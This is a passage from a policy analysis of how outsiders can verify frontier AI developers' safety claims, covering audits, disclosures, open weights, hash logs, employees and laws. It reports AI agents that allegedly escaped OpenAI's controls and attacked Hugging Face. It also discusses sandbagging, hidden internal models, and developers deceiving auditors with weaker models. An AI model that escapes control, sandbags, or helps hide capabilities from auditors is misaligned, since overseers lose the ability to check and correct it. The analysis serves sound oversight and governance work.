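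An assessor with the right assignment would need a full list of checkpoints, the biology in the training data, interviews with the people who carried out the deletion, and permission to train a copy of the model. According to UA.News, Apollo can send queries to intermediate checkpoints, which is much less access than permission to train them. Apollo's assessment is as long as an AAL-2 audit and has much of the same access, but it covers only four claims about one kind of behaviour. A favourable report from Apollo would therefore not be an AAL-2 finding about OpenAI, let alone about virology.

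### Employee-level access

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics compared the agreements with that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said such conversations help outsiders find their blind spots. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

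METR had set a higher standard in October, when it wrote that people evaluating unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that an investigation is not truly independent if the company under investigation has the final say over much of it, and noted that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the research teams. Mowshowitz thought the program fell short of Altman's promise but was glad to see it because the partners were credible and OpenAI had acted voluntarily. OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord on AI.

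OpenAI's spokesperson replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step and considers its right to explain the limits of its work publicly essential to the agreement. It says a truly independent assessment would need employee-level access, including to records a developer might try to hide.

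According to the Reuters report, the companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival, which is a real reason for caution. Brundage and colleagues suggest measures used in other industries, such as company-issued devices, work on the premises, and "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Software can also help. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, though only on small models that were not in production.

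OpenAI used some of these measures in the summer pilot, and the two researchers could still read its internal code, so a company can sometimes protect its secrets without keeping them from the assessor. Protecting secrets is also a weak reason for a company to choose who is interviewed, because an assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement could learn the same secrets from an approved employee. Choosing the interviewees mainly affects which opinions and complaints the assessor hears.

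Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company withholds access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already provide, and an arbitrator should settle disagreements. Apollo's right to report a refused attestation is a milder version of this, because readers learn that something is missing but have to decide for themselves how suspicious to be.

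### Who chooses and who pays

OpenAI chose its four assessors and could have chosen others or none. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators in this position may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access, even when they are unpaid. Apollo had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, and has published research with OpenAI. This history gives it useful experience with OpenAI's models but also more to lose if the relationship ends.

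Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to remain separate, but an assessor that its client might later buy has a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz also thought the arrangement looked much like contract work.

Financial auditors missed or tolerated fraud at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues blame failures like these on auditors who depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. In other fields, a client that accounts for more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees can put the firm's independence in question. A firm that audited only frontier AI developers and charged them equally would need at least ten clients to stay within the 10% limit, or seven for 15%. There may not be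 that many frontier developers willing to pay for audits, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Firms could also earn money from other work, as long as they kept it strictly separate from their audits.

At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 employees and Apollo at 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. By that count, the six people Apollo is sending to OpenAI are roughly a third of its staff, unless it has grown much since. It could hardly send as many to Anthropic and Google at the same time.

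Many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies used to work for them, and some still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and would require everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, they would let people who recently left the company work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction.

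Some evaluators rely on donations instead of fees. METR (2025) was seeking donations of about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. That amount might pay for one AAL-3 audit of one company for a year, if the estimates in the table are right. Donations remove the fear of losing a paying client, but METR still needs the companies to give it access.

Brundage and colleagues list other ways to pay for audits. Insurers could fund them, or a regulator could distribute money from a common pool. Businesses that use AI in risky settings could contribute, and so could the whole industry through a levy. Any of these would stop companies from rewarding lenient auditors with more work, as long as the company didn't choose the auditor either. They recommend none of them, because there is little evidence about how well each works, but in January 2026 they wanted progress by the end of the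 year. For AAL-3 they already insist that the money come from someone other than the audited company. They also propose a body that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States set up for financial auditors after Enron.

Insurers have a financial reason to accurately assess the risks they cover, because they lose money if they underestimate them. But some exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and an insurer that will never pay for a virus outbreak has little reason to find out whether a model could help cause one. Funding audits through a levy or a public fund would avoid that problem, but it would not give auditors the right to enter a company, read its messages or question an employee whom the company had not approved.

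## What the public can see: reports, open weights, public logs and employees

Contracts give OpenAI's four assessors access, but everyone else has to judge a developer's claims from what it publishes and what its employees are willing to say. Published reports, open weights, public logs and employees can each expose some kinds of covert change.

### What developers report

Developers publish system cards with new models, describing the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. Some also publish broader risk reports. To support the claim that a model has no working knowledge of virology, a card would have to state the test score, how testers tried to draw out the knowledge, the exact version tested, whether that version's safeguards were on, and how the developer removed the knowledge.

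Few developers publish this much detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (October 2026) still reported on this edition.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
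| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, run before release and published with the model | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Measured effect of the safeguards added in later training | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating that measurement | 0 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

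OpenAI scored only 35 out of 100 overall, but it disclosed more about risks and safeguards than most of the companies. For o3, its main model in May 2025 and now several generations old, it was one of four companies that published risk tests with the model and one of three that measured the effect of their safeguards. It also named the outside parties it had hired to test for risks. But it earned no points for information about the model, such as its size and design, or for computing power or the properties of the training data. Nobody outside the company could repeat the risk tests as OpenAI had run them.

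Outsiders could ask the public product virology questions, but a refusal wouldn't show whether the weights contain the knowledge. If OpenAI had said it filtered virology out of the training data, outsiders would have had no description of the data to check that claim against. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. It found five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and four of the summaries met the required standard.

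The average score in the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from stricter scoring, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The Index measures whether a company disclosed something, not whether it was true, so a developer could score well with a detailed but false account of its virology tests. Published reports are useful mainly because they commit the developer to a statement that people can later compare with other evidence. California makes such a comparison in its lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges more losses of control than the company had publicly disclosed. Reports are most likely to expose a mismatch between versions,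 because readers can ask whether the tested version named in a report is the one on sale. Six of the 13 companies, including Amazon and Meta, publish no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for customers to know which model they have.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI released a series of measurements that frontier companies usually keep secret. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. A base model has been through its main training but not the later training that turns it into a product. The measurement is log-perplexity, the average loss on text that the developer kept out of training:

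log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) · sum of ln *P*(token | earlier tokens),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *P* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

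Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and to cross them only once they can monitor their models well enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't set a first limit or a date.

The public would learn almost nothing from the figures about a covert change to a model's knowledge of virology. They describe base models, so later fine-tuning that hides or restores this knowledge would not affect them. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them, nearly all of it from later training.

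An average also hides what happens to a single subject. If one token in 10,000 of the test text concerned virology, and deleting the subject raised the loss on those tokens by 1, the average loss would rise by only 0.0001. The actual test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so it probably contains even less virology.

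Outsiders can't recompute the figures because they have neither the code nor the weights. Microsoft is a partial exception because it has access to the test text. It reported a score of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two scores are comparable because both companies' models split text into tokens the same way, which is uncommon for models from different companies.

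The release is more informative about models that a company keeps internal. Mowshowitz describes a large improvement on OpenAI's graph from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an internal model. Readers therefore learned that a stronger base model existed and roughly how much stronger it was on this measure. If every developer regularly published such a series, the public would be less likely to assume that the best model on sale is the best one that exists. However, a developer could still deceive the public by leaving a model off the graph.

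### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can check its claims about that file themselves. They can run their own virology tests, measure how quickly the model relearns the subject when retrained, and search its internal activity for signs of sandbagging. Open weights can therefore expose a capability that the developer hid and claimed to have deleted, or reveal that the developer gave its auditor a weaker model. If the audit report includes a hash of the weights, anyone who downloads the file can check whether it is the one the auditor tested.

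The same access lets anyone alter a copy. A user can run the model without the developer's filters, train away its refusals, and try to restore or add virology knowledge by fine-tuning. The developer can't recall copies that people have already made.

Publishing a model's weights is a poor way to find out whether a dangerous capability is gone. If outsiders discover that the weights still contain dangerous virology knowledge, everyone who downloaded them already has it. An auditor should test for the capability in private before release, and the public can then repeat the tests to check the auditor's work.

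Open weights don't reveal how the developer made the model either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. IBM was the only company in the Index to release code for training and running its model. DeepSeek and Alibaba published the weights of their main models but scored only 32 and 26 out of 100. An outsider can test such a model on virology but has little evidence to check a claim that its training data contained no virology.

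Publishing one model's weights also reveals nothing about the other models a developer keeps. A company could release a model trained on filtered data while its staff use a sister model trained on the unfiltered data. Outside tests of the released model would be accurate but would not cover the internal one. Wan and colleagues note that several companies publish some models and keep others closed. The most capable models are mostly closed. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, on 1 September 2026, and open models held the next four.

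### A public log of model hashes

A closed developer could publish a hash of its weights without publishing the weights. But if it put the hash on its own website, it could later post a different one and deny that the first had been there. An append-only log prevents this. Anyone can add an entry under the log's rules, but nobody can change or remove one without leaving evidence.

The web already relies on such logs. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which a trusted company vouches for the site's identity. In 2011 an intruder broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and issued false certificates for sites including Google's. Major browsers now require a site's certificate to be listed in public logs, and site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

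These logs use a hash tree. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. With four entries, whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄,

root = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)),

where *H* is the hash function. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂). The person checking hashes the third entry to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄, combines the result with *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), and compares the answer with the published root. This is called an inclusion proof.

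Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give about a million entries, so a log of that size needs proofs of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A similar short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Independent observers also have to compare the roots they receive, because otherwise an operator could show different logs to different people.

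Software for signing AI models already exists. The developer hashes a model's files and signs the list of hashes. Sigstore, an open-source project, offers tools for this and records signatures in a public append-only log. Signing mainly helps people who download a model check that the files are complete, came from the developer and were not tampered with on the way.

For a closed model, each log entry would hold the date and the hashes of the weights, system prompt, filters and routing rules. The developer should hash a short system prompt together with a secret random number, since outsiders could otherwise guess the prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it. The developer couldn't backdate a version, and after an audit anyone could see whether it had logged a new one. The auditor could then ask to test the new version.

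A log could therefore expose a change made after an audit, but only if the developer has to log every version it runs. Web browsers enforce logging by rejecting certificates that are missing from the logs. There is no comparable check that rejects answers from an unlogged model. A developer could log the audited version, restore the virology knowledge in another version and serve that one without logging it. Attestation could prevent this for customers if their software refused to connect to any machine that couldn't prove it was running a logged version, but it wouldn't cover a copy used only by staff.

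No frontier developer is known to keep a public, append-only log of hashes for the models behind its products. The closest common practice is publishing a change log, which all 13 companies in the Index do. But each change log is an ordinary document that the company writes, and none of the Index's 100 indicators requires a hash.

### Employees

Employees may know things that no test or log would reveal, because several kinds of concealment need help from many people. To train a model to fail virology tests, for example, somebody has to write the wrong answers, run the training and explain the sudden drop in scores. Staff who use a version without safeguards know that it exists, though they may not know that the company has told the public otherwise.

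The difficulty of keeping a secret grows quickly with the number of people who know it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that *n* people all stay silent for *t* years is

0.98^(*n* × *t*).

Five people would have about a 90% chance of keeping the secret for a year, and 50 people about a 36% chance. Over three years, the chance for 50 people falls to about 5%. These figures treat each person's chance of speaking as independent, but in reality people who see a colleague punished for speaking become less likely to speak themselves, and people who see one succeed may become more likely to.

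Employees are the best hope of exposing large, lasting deceptions, such as a false account of how the company trained its main model. They are less likely to expose a small fine-tuning run or a copied checkpoint, which might involve only one or two people.

Someone who speaks out risks their job, their career and sometimes a large holding of company shares. Some laws protect employees who report to the authorities, and companies can add further protections. The Index includes an indicator for whether a company publishes a whistleblower protection policy, but a published policy doesn't show how the company would treat a whistleblower.

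Under criticism, OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would remove non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise the company, from its standard exit papers. According to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024), it also released former employees from these clauses unless the clauses bound both sides, and said that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The change freed people to criticise the company but not to reveal confidential information. A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was unclear what information they were accused of leaking.

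### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really dismissed because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking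 too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. Wang warned that the remaining staff would conclude they could be dismissed too if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's requests that it keep working with outside researchers and protect its ability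 to monitor its models.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI has not described the further breach, and the researchers can't prove what motivated the company. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that all three had recently expressed alarm in public. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. His post partly supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism, but it also shows that he had criticized the company publicly before he lost his job. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. It did not pull back completely, since it signed METR as one of four assessors in November.

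The dispute affects how likely an employee would be to report a hidden dangerous capability, although nobody involved alleged that OpenAI had hidden one. Both sides agree that OpenAI objected to how the researchers handled information, and at least two of the researchers say it also objected to their contact with outside evaluators. Proof that a company had secretly restored a model's virology capability would almost certainly be confidential. An employee who took it to an evaluator would be breaking the company's rules, even if the company never punished anyone for raising concerns in general terms.

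The dismissals may already have made employees more cautious. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His report is second-hand and OpenAI disputed his description of events, but fear can keep employees silent even if it is unjustified.

### Is more disclosure enough?

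Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't give the public well-founded trust in frontier developers, because much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential and much of what a company could publish takes an expert to interpret. They add that companies that report on their own safety are "checking their own homework", which has gone badly in other industries.

The virology claim illustrates all three points. A full record of the tests might include correct answers to dangerous questions, so the developer shouldn't publish it. Most readers couldn't tell whether the elicitation was adequate, and even the specialists in the UK auditing game misjudged models whose weights they had. A company lying about the capability could also lie in its system card. Brundage and colleagues instead propose audits in which the public would get a summary or redacted version of the auditor's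 report, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator would get the full report.

None of this justifies how little companies disclose now. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the secrecy to choice because companies differ so much in what they disclose. IBM scored 95 for transparency, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Security is sometimes a weaker reason for secrecy than it seems. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

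The perplexity release also weakens the commercial case for secrecy. OpenAI acknowledged that the figures would help its competitors but published them anyway, and Microsoft followed. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that the numbers therefore can't be very sensitive commercially, and called on Anthropic to publish its own. Anthropic may have had a legal reason to wait, since it had recently sold shares to the public and its communications were restricted until 14 December.

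Disclosure and auditing also make each other more useful. If a system card names the tested version and gives its hash, an auditor knows exactly what to check. An employee is more likely to notice a deception if what they see at work contradicts a precise public claim, such as "no version in use at this company scores above chance on this virology test", than if the company has said only that its model is safe.

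A company has little commercial reason to publish such a sentence. Wan and colleagues observe that good capability scores help sell a model, while disclosing risks may lead to lawsuits. They don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects where it is weakest, and suggest that governments consider whether to require it.

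## Laws on access for auditors and penalties for concealment

Unlike a voluntary audit, a law can give auditors a right of access, so that the company no longer decides what to show them. It can also require the company to tell the truth, so that a false claim about a model's virology capabilities is illegal even before it has harmed anyone, and it can punish companies that break either rule. Most current laws on frontier AI require companies to tell the truth and fine those that don't, but they don't give auditors a right of access.

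The table compares the European Union's AI Act with five US state laws. SB and AB stand for Senate Bill and Assembly Bill.

| Law | In effect | Compulsory outside check | Ban on false statements | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | The European Commission may evaluate a model | In answers to the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
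| California SB 53 | January 2026 | None | About catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | None | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Yearly independent audit | About catastrophic risk | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | State criteria due by January 2028 | None | None for developers | None for developers |
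| California AB 1405 | Registry due by January 2029 | None, but auditors must register | None for developers | None for developers |

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2028, a developer of such models with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), California and New York law have no counterpart to this annual audit.

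The auditor checks compliance with the part of the Act on safety frameworks, the published plans in which developers explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. That part also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. An auditor could therefore argue that it has to check the virology claim and needs the model to do so. But the Act doesn't mention access to weights, fine-tuning or elicitation, so a developer could argue that the audit doesn't require access to the model.

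A developer that gave this auditor a weaker model would probably break the law. Telling the auditor that the substitute was the released model would be a materially false statement, and the ban covers private statements as well as public ones. The developer would also have withheld something the auditor needed. The Act excuses a false statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so even a careless mix-up could lead to a fine.

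The law is less clear about restoring the capability after the audit. A developer must publish a new summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, but its own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. It might decide that 90 chip-hours of fine-tuning doesn't count. Repeating the old claim about virology would still be a false statement. If only employees use the restored version, the developer hasn't "deployed" it in the Act's sense and doesn't have to publish a new report. It must still send the state's emergency management agency summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months.

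The auditor might discover the change on its next yearly visit. An employee could report it sooner, and the Act forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a violation to the state, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to act on it. That list doesn't include outside auditors, which matters given the dispute over OpenAI employees' contacts with METR.

The Act also has gaps that a developer could use without lying to an auditor. The ban on false statements applies to every frontier developer, but the fines apply only to large ones. The threshold of 10^26 operations is also high. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. A sister model of that size could keep all its virology knowledge, and the developer's statements about it would fall outside the ban.

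### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) preceded the Illinois law, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely following SB 53's definitions and structure. SB 53 has a similar ban on false statements but doesn't require an audit. A developer that voluntarily hired an auditor and gave it a weaker model would break no rule about audits, but it would break the law if it used the result to make a false statement about catastrophic risk, or if it restored the capability and repeated the old claim. The state Attorney General would depend on employees, outside researchers or an investigation of the company to find out.

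New York's amended RAISE Act follows much the same template. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee those developers. Quietly restoring a capability would not necessarily count as a reportable incident.

In September 2026 California passed two more laws, which set rules for auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessment. SB 813 expressly doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit, so a developer that deceived one of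 these organisations would not break it.

The deception might even help the developer in court. Under SB 813, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer could present a clean report on the wrong model, and the people suing would have to discover the substitution themselves.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must be independent of the company and sign a statement that they followed the rules. An auditor that knowingly tested a substitute model and certified the result could lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General, though an auditor deceived by the developer would presumably have done nothing wrong.

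### The European Union

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. It may use this power when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate serious risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with the laws that rely on developers' own reports, which fits the Act's routine duties but not the Office's power to evaluate models.

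A developer that gave these evaluators a weaker model would risk a fine. Article 101 covers failure to provide access to the model, as well as incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests. It applies to negligent as well as intentional violations, so the Commission wouldn't have to prove intent to deceive.

Deceiving a private auditor is different, because the Act doesn't give private auditors a right of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators assess the riskiest models, with some exceptions. They also agree to report the findings to the AI Office and update the report when the risks change materially. A signatory that restored its model's virology capabilities without updating the report would break that commitment. The code is voluntary,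 and Meta refused to sign it. Developers that don't sign must still assess and reduce serious risks under the Act, but they have to show some other way that they do.

An employee-only copy of a model may fall outside the EU AI Act. The Act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the EU market, and its preamble describes an exception for models used only in internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The Commission could ask about such a copy while investigating the public model, but it would first have to suspect that the copy existed.

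### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

The US has no federal law of this kind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) says it is one page long and that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

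The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, including in biosecurity, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the same controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A committee of the board receives the reports. A developer could pass such an assessment while making a false claim about its model's virology capabilities, if its monitoring ran properly and the assessor never tested the model.

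Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The quoted commitments also don't define how much access the auditor gets, which versions of a model it must see, what it may publish, or what happens if a company misleads it. Giving the auditor a weaker model would break a promise, but the accord has no penalty for that. A state or federal authority might be able to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice under some other law.

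The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would make outside review compulsory. It would set national rules on independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke the licences of those that did poor work, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification. A top OpenAI executive has also endorsed compulsory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

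In mid-September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a vote in December, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The office of his co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, said the bill would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If Congress passed it in that form, the first mandatory audit in Illinois might never happen.

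### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under general laws that don't mention AI. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of violating the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The filing includes a claim of "misleading statements to consumers and the public", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

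The state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If a court found that OpenAI had knowingly misdescribed those controls, its conduct would be close to the covert change in which a developer describes its safeguards as if they covered every version of its model.

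The published accounts of the suit describe no allegation that OpenAI understated its models' capabilities or gave an auditor the wrong model. On capabilities, the state argues almost the reverse. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the Attorney General's office as saying that OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous".

The case also shows that a legal power to demand information can be weak in practice. The Attorney General opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the state's account is right, an investigator with a subpoena learned less about OpenAI in two months than METR and Redwood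 learned in three weeks on its premises. However, METR and Redwood were there by invitation and studied only OpenAI's monitoring.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and, as AP reports, to give up any profits from the conduct. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total penalty could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the rate. Eighty incidents would come to $200,000, while a million misled users would come to $2.5 billion.

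### What a fine is worth

A simple model of deterrence compares what a developer gains from concealment with the penalty it can expect:

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine.

For a developer with a yearly turnover of $40 billion, the EU's maximum penalty of 3% is $1.2 billion. If the developer thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $120 million, or about one day's turnover. On this calculation, concealment would be profitable whenever it was worth more than $120 million.

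| Maximum fine | Expected at 10% detection | Expected at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 3% of turnover: $1.2 billion | $120 million | $600 million |
| Illinois, later violation: $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| Illinois, first violation: $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |

This company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, so the Illinois fine alone would hardly affect its decision. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. That $1 billion threshold is a thousand times the largest fine for a first violation.

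Multiplying the chance of detection has the same effect on the expected penalty as multiplying the fine by the same factor. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 40% would increase the expected EU penalty from $120 million to $480 million, and so would keeping it at 10% and raising the fine to 12% of turnover. But after an auditor detects a hidden capability, regulators still have to show that the developer is to blame. If they could do that in only half the cases, the expected penalty at a 10% chance of detection would fall from $120 million to $60 million.

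The calculation leaves out several losses that may be larger than the fine. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a quarter of the company's turnover came from the EU, losing that market for six months would cost it $5 billion in sales, so a 10% chance of this is an expected loss of $500 million. People harmed by a virus that the model helped to create could sue for far more, and the Illinois law doesn't remove duties under other laws. A company caught lying about biological weapons would also lose customers and staff, and find it harder to convince the next auditor.

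Other omitted factors weaken the deterrent. The $1.2 billion is a maximum, and regulators often settle for less. The managers who decide to conceal a result may earn a bonus for an early release and leave the company before anyone finds out. A developer that expects to be far ahead of its competitors, or close to bankruptcy, might accept almost any fine.

### Objections to compulsory audits

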